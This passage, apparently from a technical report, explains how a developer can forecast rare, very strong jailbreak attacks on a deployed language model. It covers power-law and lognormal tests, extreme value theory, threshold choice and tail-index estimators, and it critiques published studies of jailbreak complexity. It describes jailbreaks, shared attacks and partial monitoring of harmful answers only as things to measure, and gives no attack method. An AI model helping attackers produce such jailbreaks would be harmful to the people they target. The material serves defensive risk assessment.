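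The goodness-of-fit test avoids these errors, but it often fails to detect a wrong curve when the sample is small. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, lognormal and exponential data both passed as power laws on average with 100 or fewer observations. Virkar and Clauset ran a similar test on values sorted into bins, like those in the table for the invented record. Their lognormal data passed as a power law up to about 300 observations, and with coarser bins, it would have taken more observations to reject the power law. These results are for the average p-value, so some larger samples would pass too.

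A developer may need considerably more than 300 observations. Virkar and Clauset used a lognormal with a log-standard deviation of 2, and their threshold was at about its top 11%. A lognormal looks more like a power law further out in the tail, so it should take more data to tell the two apart when the threshold is at the top 1%.

All of these tests depend on the number of exceedances, which can be tiny even if the data set is large. Of the 24 data sets, the one on electrical blackouts had 59 exceedances among its 211 observations, and the one on religious denominations had 39 among 103. Both passed the goodness-of-fit test comfortably, with p-values of 0.62 and 0.42, but so few observations could hardly have ruled out a power law. If a developer set a threshold of 100 for the invented record, only ten accounts would remain, and a good fit would be almost no evidence for a power law.

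Copied attacks can make the test reject a correct power law. The artificial data sets consist of independent draws, but real attackers share jailbreaks, so their scores cluster and stray further from a smooth curve than independent scores would. Copies also make the comparison with the lognormal look more conclusive than it is. Linking accounts and grouping near-copies before the test reduces both errors.

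Incomplete monitoring also changes the shape of the data. If a developer reviews a random tenth of harmful answers, an account that obtained 50 will have a recorded score of about five, and many accounts that obtained only a few will have a score of zero. *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (Sormunen, Leskelä and Saramäki, 2024) simulated this kind of sampling for several distributions. It tested a version of the procedure by Clauset and colleagues and a rival method that accepts a power law if three estimates of the tail index are all above 1/4.

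The method based on Clauset and colleagues rejected many true power laws, and did so more often when the sample was thinner. This was mainly because its search for a threshold tended to settle on very low scores, where the sampling had distorted the curve most. The rival method recognised all samples from pure power laws, but it also accepted the vast majority of lognormals with a log-standard deviation of 1.3. The lognormals for the worked example and the invented record have log-standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.65, so the method would probably have called both of them power laws. A lognormal that wide can have an apparent tail index well above zero at any score a developer is likely to observe.

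Wrongly accepting a power law usually makes the forecast overestimate the risk, while wrongly rejecting one in favour of a lognormal makes it underestimate the risk. Sormunen and colleagues found that the likelihood comparison made fewer errors of both kinds than the goodness-of-fit test. A developer with partial records should therefore give the comparison more weight and check whether the result holds at a higher threshold, since thinning affects high scores least.

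Network researchers have disagreed over the same methods. Sormunen and colleagues recount that one team used the procedure by Clauset and colleagues and concluded that networks with power-law connections are rare, while a second team, using the method based on the tail index, found more. The teams disagreed partly because they used different definitions. The first looked for an exact power law above some threshold, and the second accepted any curve that approaches a power law far enough out. The broader definition is more relevant to forecasting rare attackers, but it is harder to test because the data may end before the curve gets close to a power law.

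### A test that uses only the logarithms

Corral and González have several objections to the procedure by Clauset and colleagues. They see no theoretical reason why the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance should mark the start of a power law, and they report that the procedure rejected simulated data with a true power-law tail. Their alternative includes a simple test aimed specifically at the lognormal.

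The test uses the same logarithms as the estimate of α. The analyst divides each exceedance by the threshold and takes the logarithm, then divides the standard deviation of these logarithms by their mean to get the *logarithmic coefficient of variation*. If the scores follow a power law, these logarithms follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the coefficient is 1 in theory for any α. If the scores follow a lognormal, the logarithms have a tail that falls faster than an exponential's, and the coefficient is below 1.

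To allow for chance, the analyst simulates many power-law samples of the same size and calculates the coefficient for each. If the coefficient for the real data is below the 5th percentile of the simulated ones, the analyst rejects the power law in favour of the lognormal. A value above the 95th percentile also counts against the power law, but a lognormal would not explain it. A mixture of distributions could explain it, for instance if attacks by most attackers had a thin tail and attacks by a few much more capable ones had a heavy tail.

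In the worked example, the lognormal has a coefficient of about 0.92 above its one-in-100 level of 33. With 400 exceedances from about 40,000 observations, a true power law would give a coefficient that low about 5% of the time, so the test would have only an even chance of detecting the lognormal. With 1,000 exceedances from 100,000 observations, the chance of detecting it rises to about nine in ten.

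The coefficient depends on how far out in the lognormal the threshold lies, not on the lognormal's median or standard deviation. The same figures therefore apply to the invented record, where 1,000 of the 100,000 accounts scored above 10. The developer could expect a fairly clear answer if each of the 1,000 accounts belonged to a different attacker, but if they belonged to 400 attackers, the chance of detecting a lognormal would drop to about one in two. If the curve held only above 30, just 120 accounts would remain and the chance would be roughly one in eight. Corral and González designed the test for continuous scores without ties, but in the record, hundreds of accounts share a few whole-number scores. A common workaround is to add a small random number to each score, as the tail-index method that Sormunen and colleagues tested does.

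Corral and González point out that the comparison is lopsided because, above a fixed threshold, a power law is a limiting case of the lognormal, reached as the lognormal becomes wider and its median falls. The test therefore cannot rule out every lognormal, even when it shows that a lognormal fits no better than the power law.

The choice of threshold matters here too. In the test on earthquakes worldwide, a power law was no worse than a lognormal only above a magnitude of about 7.5. The α fitted above that level was about 1.1, compared with the usual value of about 0.67. A tenfold rise in earthquake size would then divide the count by about 13 rather than by five.

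Two careful analyses can disagree even with a lot of data. Clauset and colleagues firmly rejected a pure power law for more than 19,000 Californian earthquakes recorded between 1910 and 1992, but Corral and González confirmed one for earthquakes in Southern California between 1981 and 2010. Corral and González used a different measure of size and a different method, which may explain the disagreement. Attackers are far harder to record consistently than earthquakes, so a developer should not expect one test on one month of data to establish the shape of the tail.

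### A claim that jailbreaks have natural limits

The largest published test for power laws in jailbreaks, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), reaches a much more confident conclusion. It uses 2,224,629 conversations with language models, most from public collections such as WildChat and some from attack competitions at the DEF CON hacker conference. It divides them into successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful ones and normal use, then scores a sample of 103,981 on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how well the text compresses.

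This gave 36 combinations of measure and conversation type. Creo and colleagues fitted a power law to each and compared it with an exponential and a lognormal. They found no power law in any of the 36 and inferred "natural limits on jailbreak development". They also took the result as evidence against an endless arms race between attackers and defenders. If they were right, a developer could worry much less about the tail.

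An earlier study with one of the same researchers had reached the opposite conclusion. In *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024) fitted power laws to the length and complexity of about 40,000 conversations in which testers tried to make Anthropic's early models misbehave. They described the results as signs of a "scale-free" structure. The journal version came out under the same title in 2025, four months after Creo and colleagues reported finding no power laws.

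The evidence for that earlier conclusion is weak. Burden and colleagues reported fitted exponents without comparing the power law with any alternative, and they acknowledged that their data did not span the several orders of magnitude needed to identify a power law firmly. Some of the exponents are also very large. For the length of harmless conversations, α was about 12.8, so doubling the length would divide the count by about 7,000. Many other curves could fit a tail that falls this quickly over a narrow range just as well.

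A more basic problem with the negative result is its criterion. Creo and colleagues defined power-law behaviour as "p>0.05 for comparisons against both exponential and lognormal distributions". In a likelihood comparison, a p-value above 0.05 means that neither curve fits the data clearly better. Read literally, the criterion accepts a power law only if both comparisons are inconclusive, so it would reject a power law that fit clearly better than the exponential.

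Of the 24 data sets that Clauset and colleagues analysed, this rule accepts only four as power laws: bird sightings, blackouts, religious denominations and email address books. These have between 39 and 196 exceedances, so the rule mostly selects small samples. It rejects the word counts, the one convincing power law in the collection, because the power law fits better than the exponential by nine standard deviations. In a large sample, one of these two distributions nearly always fits clearly better, so finding no power laws in 36 large samples is roughly what one would expect from this rule, whatever the true shape of the tails.

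Creo and colleagues may also have checked which curve fit better in each comparison, but they do not report the signs of the ratios or any goodness-of-fit test. Their code is public, so other researchers could check. They have posted only one version of the paper, dated 6 July 2025, and it contains the criterion in this form.

Even if the lognormal or the exponential had won all 36 comparisons, this would not imply an upper limit, because neither distribution has one. In the worked example, the lognormal puts one observation in 27 million above 3,200, and a deployed model may well face enough attempts for that to matter. Evidence for a limit would have to include a negative tail index, which means that the tail ends at a finite score. Creo and colleagues did not test for this.

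Some of the 12 measures could not have followed a power law. One is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which cannot exceed 1. Another is based on the logarithm of how probable a language model finds the text, and taking logarithms turns a power law into an exponential. For example, earthquake energies roughly follow a power law, while magnitudes, which are logarithms of energy, follow an exponential. The exponential distribution of magnitudes does not mean that large earthquakes are less dangerous than their energies indicate.

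The other main finding, that jailbreaks are about as complex as normal conversations, concerns typical conversations, not the tail. Creo and colleagues measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which compares random pairs of one jailbreak and one normal conversation. It is 1 if every jailbreak is more complex than every normal conversation, −1 in the opposite case and 0 if neither type tends to be more complex. Their comparisons averaged 0.016. Making one jailbreak in 10,000 extraordinarily complex could change that figure by at most 0.0002.

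The complexity of a text is a poor measure of how strong an attack is. Burden and colleagues give three example conversations that all end with instructions for making a bomb. By one estimate, the complexity of the user's messages is 352 in the first, 134 in the second and 115 in the third. They consider the third the most worrying because it requires so little effort. A short, simple message that works on any question would be a very strong attack but would have a low complexity score.

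The labels add to this problem. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automated classifier gave both the user's and the model's messages a toxicity score above 0.5, whatever the user's intentions. That definition could include a user trading insults with a chatbot. It might also miss the kind of conversation that matters most for a safety case, in which someone politely obtains a complete procedure for making a poison, and count it as normal.

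Creo and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover only jailbreaks that users attempted during the study period. They leave open whether advanced actors, such as researchers, could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks that ordinary users would then copy. They call the present balance between attackers and defenders fragile.

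## Fitting the tail with extreme value theory

When tests cannot distinguish a power law from a lognormal, a developer can try to fit the tail without choosing either. Extreme value theory makes this possible because, far enough out, the tails of most common distributions take the same two-parameter form. For a lognormal, no realistic data set reaches that far, so the fitted curve is accurate over moderate distances but increasingly inaccurate over long ones.

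### Two limit theorems

The average of many independent draws is roughly normal for a very wide range of distributions. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the counterpart for the highest draw. Let M_n be the highest of n independent draws from one distribution. To compare maxima from samples of different sizes, subtract a number b_n and divide by a positive number a_n, both chosen for each n. If the distribution of the result approaches a limit as n grows, and the limit is not a single point, then up to a change of location and scale the limit must be

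P((M_n − b_n)/a_n ≤ x) → exp[−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)]

for every x at which 1 + ξx is positive. The *tail index* ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the only thing about the original distribution that survives in the shape of the limit. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)).

The sign of ξ determines which of three cases applies. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) gives the limit for a standard example of each. The last two columns of the table show the levels that one draw in 1,000 and one draw in a million exceed.

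| Tail index | Kind of tail | Example | One in 1,000 | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Like a power law, with ξ = 1/α | Power law with α = 2, starting at 1 (ξ = 0.5) | 32 | 1,000 |
| Zero | Thinner than any power law in the end | Exponential with a mean of 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Negative | Ends at a finite value | Uniform between 0 and 1 (ξ = −1) | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

The theorem applies only if a limit exists. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020) uses a convenient condition based on the *reciprocal hazard* r(x), which is the survival function divided by the probability density at x. It measures how far the score has to rise for the tail to thin out noticeably. If the slope of r approaches a constant towards the upper end of the distribution, the limit exists and ξ equals that constant. The slope is 0 for the exponential,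 where r is constant; 1/α for a power law, where r is x/α; and −1 for the uniform distribution, where r is 1 − x. Some distributions have no limit, such as one whose survival function falls as slowly as 1/ln x, but they are unusual.

A developer could apply this theorem by recording the highest attack score of each day, but a month would provide only about 30 numbers. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem makes better use of the data because it covers every observation above a threshold u. If a score X exceeds u, its *excess* is X − u. As u rises towards the upper end of the distribution, the probability that the excess is larger than y approaches

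P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the survival function of the *generalized Pareto distribution*. The scale σ is positive, has the same units as the score, and depends on u. When ξ is 0, the curve is the exponential e^(−y/σ), and when ξ is negative, it reaches zero at y = −σ/ξ. The two theorems apply to the same distributions, with the same ξ. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2009) cites the textbook by Embrechts, Klüppelberg and Mikosch for this link.

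The developer therefore doesn't need to model the 82,000 accounts in the invented record that scored zero, or the 17,000 that scored above zero but no more than 10. The developer only needs to count them to calculate the share of all accounts above the threshold. The generalized Pareto has one more parameter to fit than a pure power law, which is the special case where σ = ξu.

### Choosing the threshold

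The theorem describes the limit as the threshold rises, but in practice the analyst has to choose one. The trade-off between bias and sample size is the same as for a power law, but the usual tools for choosing a threshold rely on *threshold stability*, which means that if the excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, so do the excesses over any higher threshold v. The tail index stays the same and the scale becomes σ + ξ(v − u).

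The *mean-excess plot* uses this property without fitting anything. For each candidate threshold, the analyst averages the excesses over it and plots the average against the threshold. If ξ is below 1, the theoretical average is σ/(1 − ξ), and σ changes linearly with the threshold, so the plot should be a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). A slope of 0.5 corresponds to a ξ of one third. A flat line indicates an exponential tail, and a falling line indicates a tail with an upper limit. The analyst looks for the lowest threshold above which the plot is roughly straight.

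Coles describes the *parameter stability plot* in a widely used textbook. The analyst fits the distribution at each candidate threshold and plots the estimates of ξ. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) recommends the lowest threshold above which the estimates are about constant, allowing for their uncertainty. But neighbouring estimates share most of their data, so a run of similar values is weaker evidence of stability than it appears.

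Both plots take a lot of judgement to read. Each point at the right-hand end of a mean-excess plot is an average of only a few observations, and *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) warns that the largest of them can change that end of the plot drastically. If ξ is 1 or more, the theoretical mean is infinite, and Ghosh and Resnick proved that the plot then approaches a random curve instead of a line.

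A straight mean excess plot is also poor evidence against a lognormal, because an analyst would have trouble seeing the lognormal's slight bend in real data. In the worked example, where the lognormal has a median of 1 and a log-standard deviation of 1.5, the mean excess is 30 at a threshold of 33, 69 at 103 and 143 at 265. The slope falls only from 0.55 to 0.46 while the number of exceedances drops a hundredfold.

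Automatic methods choose a threshold without the analyst's judgement, but they still disagree with one another. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviewed more than 40 procedures and applied most of them to 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals above 2 mm, recorded in Padua between 1878 and 2016. Fourteen methods based on the generalized Pareto or an extension of it used between 34 and 663 exceedances. Their estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but their estimates of the 100-year rainfall ranged only from 108 to 125 mm. A higher ξ tends to come with a smaller σ, and the two differences partly cancel when the extrapolation is short.

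Another 21 methods, built mainly for power-law tails, gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm. Fitting a pure power law above the threshold chosen by the rule of Clauset and colleagues gave 146 mm. All these estimates are of a 100-year level from 139 summers of data, which requires hardly any extrapolation. The methods are likely to disagree more when a developer uses 100,000 accounts to estimate the one-in-a-million level.

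Belzile and Davison simulated samples of 2,000 observations and looked for the threshold that best estimated the level exceeded by one observation in 1,000. That threshold usually had 10% to 13% of the data above it. No selection procedure found good thresholds for every distribution. They conclude that there is usually no "correct threshold", because real distributions change gradually from bulk to tail. The share of observations above the threshold should shrink as the sample grows, so 10% would be too large a share for 100,000 accounts.

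Trying many thresholds also lets the developer pick a favourable result. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* fitted generalized Pareto tails to the toxicity of text from four open language models, at five thresholds from the top 5% to the top 1%. At the top 3%, the tail indices of two models with similar average toxicity appeared to differ by 0.14. No pair of models passed the same test for a difference at any of the other four thresholds. For one of the two models, the estimates of the tail index ξ had a standard deviation of 0.17 across a wider scan of thresholds, which is larger than the apparent difference. The developer should choose the threshold rule before seeing the forecasts and report results for a range of thresholds around the one it selects.

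### Fitting, checking and extrapolating

After setting the threshold, the developer estimates ξ and σ by maximum likelihood. In the invented record, 1,000 accounts scored above 10, and 12% of them scored above 30 and 1% above 100. With a threshold of 10, the maximum-likelihood fit to these counts has ξ = 0.469 and σ = 5.51. In practice, the developer would use the individual scores and treat a whole-number score of 11 as a value between 10.5 and 11.5.

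This curve has two parameters and was fitted to only two shares, so its perfect match to the counts is no evidence that it is right. The highest score provides a weak independent check. Under the fitted curve, one account in 100,000 would score above 298, and the highest score among the 100,000 accounts was 290. But the curve also implies that the highest score in a sample of this size would fall between about 180 and 1,200 nine times out of ten, so a rather different score would also have passed the check.

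With individual scores, the developer can check the fit better. A *quantile–quantile plot* compares the observed excesses, in order, with the values expected under the fitted curve, and the developer can look for a systematic bend at the upper end. Refitting at a threshold of 30 should give about the same ξ and a σ near 14.9. The developer can also run the Anderson–Darling test, a formal goodness-of-fit test that gives extra weight to the ends of the distribution.

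These checks can catch serious mistakes. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, an automatic classifier rated toxicity from 0 to 1. Fits to the top 5% of these ratings gave tail indices between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean extremely heavy tails with no upper limit, although no rating could exceed 1. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the fit for three of the four models. The fits went wrong because ratings of clearly toxic text piled up just below 1. The study then replaced each rating s with ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. This gave tail indices between −0.18 and 0 for the top 1%, and the test no longer rejected any of the fits. A developer who uses an automatic judge to rate the severity of answers from 0 to 1 could easily run into the same problem.

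If the fit passes, the developer can extrapolate with it. The *return level* x_m is the level that one observation in m exceeds:

x_m = u + (σ/ξ)[(m·p)^ξ − 1]

Here u is the threshold, σ and ξ are the fitted scale and tail index, and p is the share of all observations above u. The product m·p is the expected number of exceedances among m observations. Setting p(1 + ξ(x_m − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) equal to 1/m and solving for x_m gives the formula. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes u + σ ln(m·p).

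For the invented record, u is 10 and p is 0.01, so the one-in-a-million level is 10 + (5.51/0.469)[10,000^0.469 − 1], or about 880. The power law fitted by eye to the same record gives 1,000, and the lognormal gives about 550. Under the generalized Pareto, about 0.76 accounts in a million would pass the feared score of 1,000, compared with one under the power law and 0.16 under the lognormal. The generalized Pareto forecast is much closer to the power law because, with a positive ξ, the curve becomes a power law far out, here with an α of about 2.1. The forecast therefore favors the power law, even though the method avoids an explicit choice between the two curves.

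The chance that at least one of n independent observations exceeds the one-in-n return level is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63% for any large n. A return level is therefore not a worst case, though people often misread it as one. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, make this point about forecasts of a deployed model's worst failure. The figures in Belzile and Davison (2020) imply a 26% chance of two or more exceedances.

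A developer who wants a level that probably nobody will pass needs one much higher than the return level. For a 5% chance that any of n observations exceeds it, the level should be one that about 1 in 19.5n observations exceeds. For a million accounts in the invented example, that is roughly 3,500, four times the return level of 880. Both numbers assume that the fitted curve is exactly right, and would need wider margins to allow for sampling error in ξ and σ.

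### Why the lognormal stays awkward

The lognormal has a limiting tail index of 0, the same as the exponential, but it approaches this limit extremely slowly. Even a developer who knew that attack scores were lognormal would therefore make a bad mistake by setting ξ to 0 and fitting only σ.

The slope of the reciprocal hazard shows how slowly. At any finite level, this slope acts as a local tail index. For a lognormal with a median of 1 and a log-standard deviation s, it is

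(s + z)·M(z) − 1, with z = ln(x)/s

where M(z) is the survival function of a standard normal distribution at z divided by its density there. In the worked example, s is 1.5. The level that one observation in 1,000 exceeds is 103, where z is 3.09 and M(z) is 0.297. The local tail index is 4.59 × 0.297 − 1, or 0.36. The matching scale is the reciprocal hazard itself, s·x·M(z), or about 45.9.

A generalized Pareto curve with these two values matches the lognormal as closely as possible at the top 0.1%, with no sampling error. The table compares its forecasts with the true levels and with the forecasts from an exponential tail of the same scale.

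| Share above the level | Local tail index | True level | Forecast with ξ = 0.36 | Forecast with ξ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.44 | 33 | – | – |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.36 | 103 | 103 | 103 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.32 | 265 | 268 | 209 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.29 | 600 | 650 | 315 |
| 1 in a million | 0.26 | 1,249 | about 1,530 | 420 |
| 1 in ten million | 0.25 | 2,438 | about 3,560 | 526 |

The forecast with a ξ of 0.36 is about 1% too high one step beyond the matching point, 22% too high at one in a million and 46% too high at one in ten million. The error grows because the forecast holds the local tail index at 0.36, while the true value keeps falling. It is still much more accurate than the forecast with the limiting value of 0, which is a third of the true level at one in a million. It is also more accurate than the power law through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels, which gives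 about 3,200.

More data would not bring the lognormal close to its limit. In this example, the local tail index drops to 0.1 only at a level that fewer than one in 10^45 observations exceed. *On accompanying measures and asymptotic expansions in limit theorems* (2020) finds that when the limiting ξ is 0, the error in the limiting approximation for maxima usually shrinks only logarithmically with sample size. *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012) notes that even a million observations may be too few for the limiting form to hold.

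Statisticians call a curve that uses the local tail index instead of the limiting one a *penultimate approximation*, because it describes the tail shortly before it reaches its limiting, or "ultimate", form. According to *The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications)* (2024), Fisher and Tippett noticed the slow convergence for the normal distribution in 1928 and proposed the first such approximation. Belzile and Davison's 2020 paper uses a later result by Richard Smith, who showed that the slope of the reciprocal hazard at the threshold is a better value for ξ than the limit.

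An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit makes a similar correction by itself, since it follows the data rather than the theoretical limit. In their review of thresholds, Belzile and Davison fitted a million exceedances from a lognormal with a log-standard deviation of 1. They estimated ξ at 0.28 for the top 20% of the distribution and 0.22 for the top 1%. The fit to the top 20% overestimated the one-in-1,000 level by less than 3%, while a curve with ξ set to 0 gave half the true value. Lognormal data should therefore produce a positive estimate of ξ, so a positive estimate does not show that the tail is a power law.

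Other distributions share the lognormal's problem. *On the penultimate tail behavior of Weibull-type models* (2011) proves that a broad family of tails with a limiting ξ of 0 can resemble power laws at finite levels if they are heavier than exponential, or tails with an upper limit if they are lighter. The normal distribution has no upper limit, yet Belzile and Davison found a ξ of −0.12 when they fitted ten million values from its top 10%, and −0.09 for its top 1%. A negative ξ alone therefore doesn't show that attacks have a maximum strength.

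For lognormal data, the error makes the forecast too high, which is the safer direction. For other distributions, it makes the forecast too low. For the absolute value of a Student t variable with six degrees of freedom, the limiting ξ is 0.17, but the local value at the top 20% is −0.08. A curve with that local value puts the one-in-1,000 level 22% too low. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) warns that extrapolation amplifies such parameter errors.

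Changing the scale of measurement can help reveal the problem. *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) describes two hypothetical analysts who study the largest disk in each of 100 boxes. The analyst who works with radii badly underestimates the chance of very large disks, while the one who works with areas and converts the results does much better. The scale matters because some scales bring the data closer to the limiting form.

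The developer could fit the tail once to the attack scores and once to their logarithms. If the scores follow a power law, both fits should give the same forecast apart from sampling error. In the worked example, the scores are lognormal and both fits are matched at the top 0.1%. The fit to the logarithms gives a one-in-a-million level of about 1,080, and the fit to the scores gives 1,530. The true level is 1,249. The truth will not always lie between the two forecasts, but a large gap would mean that the result depends on the arbitrary choice between scores and logarithms.

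### What the fit assumes

The basic theorems require independent draws from one fixed distribution. They can be used when dependence is weak, but not when shared jailbreaks produce clusters of high scores. To avoid such clusters, hydrologists often keep only the highest value from each storm. In Belzile and Davison's simulations with correlated data, ignoring the dependence led to large overestimates of return levels.

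Clustering also changes what a return level means. If exceedances come in groups of five on average, the chance that at least one of n observations exceeds the one-in-n level is about 18%, compared with 63% without clustering. But when one does, several others will probably follow, so a developer that plans to investigate every very high score by hand should prepare for a month with five of them.

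Belzile and Davison kept only the July to September data from Padua to bring it closer to a fixed distribution. A developer could similarly analyze only a period in which its model and safeguards did not change, though this would leave fewer scores. Restricting the period would not help if the most capable attackers had not arrived yet.

Finally, the threshold must be far enough into the tail that the generalized Pareto form holds from there to the level of interest. The checks described above test the fit only within the range of the data. Passing them is weak evidence that the fit holds at a level ten or a hundred times rarer than anything in the record, especially if local values of ξ are still changing.

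Extrapolation can fail badly, as it did for rainfall on the coast of Venezuela. In December 1999, about 911 mm fell there in three days, and the resulting landslides and debris flows killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison (2020) report that a fit to the annual maxima up to 1998 had implied a return period of about 18 million years for such an event. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates. The daily data used in the original analysis began in 1961, ten years after a nearby station recorded 529 mm in one day.

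## Estimating the tail index from few observations

A forecast of rare attacks depends mainly on the tail index ξ, and a developer may have only a few dozen scores from which to estimate it. In the invented record, 1,000 accounts scored above 10 but only 120 above 30, and linking accounts that belong to the same attacker would leave fewer. Suppose 25 independent scores above a threshold give an estimated ξ of 0.5. That is enough for a rough forecast of the level exceeded a tenth as often as the threshold. For the level exceeded a thousandth as often, the uncertainty spans more than a factor of ten, even if the power law is exactly right.

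### The Hill estimator

The most common estimator of ξ for heavy tails is the one that Bruce Hill proposed in 1975. The analyst takes the k highest scores, uses the next-highest score as the threshold u, and averages the logarithms of the ratios:

ξ = (1/k) Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

The average of ln(xᵢ/u) over the k scores above u is the reciprocal of the maximum-likelihood estimate of the tail exponent α for an exact power law. Such a law has probability density (α/x)(x/u)^(−α) at any x above u, so the log-likelihood of k independent scores is k ln α − α Σ ln(xᵢ/u), plus a term that does not contain α. Its derivative with respect to α is k/α − Σ ln(xᵢ/u), which is zero when 1/α equals the average of ln(xᵢ/u).

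Under an exact power law, the same logarithms have an exponential distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both ξ, so the average of k of them has a standard error of ξ/√k. With 25 scores and an estimate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.1, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.70.

Under a power law, the level exceeded d times less often than the threshold is d^ξ times as high. The level exceeded 1,000 times less often is therefore about 32 times the threshold, with an interval from 8 to 122 times.

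That interval is too low at both ends because it treats the estimate as normally distributed. The sum of the logarithms follows a gamma distribution, which is skewed. Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026) base their analysis of the Hill estimator on this fact in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*. For the 25 scores, the gamma distribution gives an interval for ξ of 0.35 to 0.77, so the level is between 11 and 208 times the threshold. The upper end of the level's range matters most to a developer, and the simple formula understates it by 40%.

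Gösgens and colleagues also point out that overestimating α is more harmful than underestimating it. If the true α is 2 and the estimate is 10% too high, the forecast probability of exceeding 32 times the threshold is half the true value, and the probability of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold is a quarter of it. An estimate that is too low only makes the developer more cautious than necessary. They therefore study a conservative version that multiplies the estimated α by a number below 1. To keep the chance of overestimating α at 5% with 25 scores, that number has to be about 0.70. The ξ used in the forecast then rises from 0.5 to 0.72, and the forecast level rises from 32 to 144 times the threshold.

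### Estimators that assume less

The Hill estimator always gives a positive ξ, because log(xᵢ/u) is positive for every score xᵢ above the threshold u. For exponential data, whose true ξ is 0, the estimate averages about 0.18 when applied to the top 1% of the distribution. A positive Hill estimate is therefore not evidence of a power law, and the estimator cannot detect an upper limit.

Generalized Pareto maximum likelihood works whether ξ is positive, negative or zero, but it must also estimate the scale σ. For independent scores, the standard error of the ξ estimate is (1 + ξ)/√k. This formula holds only if ξ is above −1/2, a condition that *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series* (Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025) also requires for its results.

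The moment estimator, which Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan introduced in 1989, starts with the Hill estimate M₁ and corrects it with M₂, the average of the squared logarithms:

ξ = M₁ + 1 − ½ / (1 − M₁²/M₂)

For an exact power law, M₂ is on average twice the square of M₁ and the correction is about zero. For thinner tails the correction is negative, so the estimate can fall below zero.

The Pickands estimator uses only three of the sorted scores. With k scores in the tail, it compares the gap between the scores ranked k/4 and k/2 with the gap between those ranked k/2 and k. The estimate of ξ is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the second.

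| Estimator | What it assumes above the threshold | Standard error for k = 25, ξ = 0.5 | 95% interval | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | Power law | 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.70 | Tail is thinner than a power law |
| Moment | Any limiting tail, positive scores | 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.94 | Adding a constant to all scores changes the result |
| Generalized Pareto | Generalized Pareto tail | 0.30 | −0.09 to 1.09 | ξ is near or below −1/2 |
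| Pickands | Any limiting tail | about 0.8 | about −1 to 2 | Few scores, or ties among them |

The generalized Pareto interval includes negative values, so 25 scores are too few to rule out an upper limit on attack strength. The interval also includes values above 1, for which the average score would be infinite. When ξ is 0.5, the generalized Pareto fit needs nine times as many scores as the Hill estimate to reach the same precision. The Hill interval is narrower because the analyst assumes a power law, and 25 scores are too few to test that assumption.

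Tied scores are especially a problem for the Pickands estimator, because a gap of zero between the scores it compares leaves the estimate undefined, and accounts with whole-number scores often tie. Tsourti and Panaretos, in *Extreme Value Index Estimators and Smoothing Alternatives*, compared many estimators by simulation and found that none was best in every case. With few scores, it is reasonable to report the generalized Pareto fit as the main result and the Hill estimate as the result if the tail were a power law.

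### Choosing how many scores to use

A larger k makes the estimate less noisy but more biased. The table shows by how much for the lognormal from the worked example. It gives the average Hill estimate for a sample of 2,500 attackers and the resulting forecast of the level that one attacker in 100,000 exceeds. The true level is 600.

| Scores used (k) | Average Hill estimate | Forecast level | 95% margin, as a factor either way |
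|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 760 | 7.6 |
| 25 | 0.51 | 1,100 | 4.0 |
| 125 | 0.63 | 2,500 | 2.6 |
| 250 | 0.71 | 4,700 | 2.2 |

With 25 scores, the forecast is nearly twice the true level, but a typical interval still includes it. With 250 scores, the interval runs from about 2,100 to 10,700 and misses the true level by a wide margin. Using more scores narrows the interval but makes the forecast less accurate. The standard error doesn't reflect this loss of accuracy because it measures only the noise that would remain if the power law were exact.

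The usual tool for choosing k is a *Hill plot*, a parameter stability plot that shows the Hill estimate for every k. The curve jumps around at small k, where the estimate uses very few scores, and usually drifts at large k as ordinary scores enter the average. A level stretch in between suggests that a power law holds there, and the height of that stretch is the estimate of ξ.

This reading can easily mislead on lognormal data. In the sample of 2,500, the average estimate rises only from 0.48 to 0.55 as k goes from 15 to 50, while the standard error at these values of k is between 0.08 and 0.12. The rise is therefore hard to see and the plot appears to settle near 0.5, so an analyst could estimate ξ as 0.5 when its limiting value is 0.

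One variant plots the estimates against the logarithm of k, which spreads out the estimates based on only the highest scores. *On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data* (2014) cites a proof that this version is more accurate when the data do not follow a strict power law. The variant would help an analyst notice the slow decline towards the left, but with 2,500 lognormal scores the noise there would still hide most of it.

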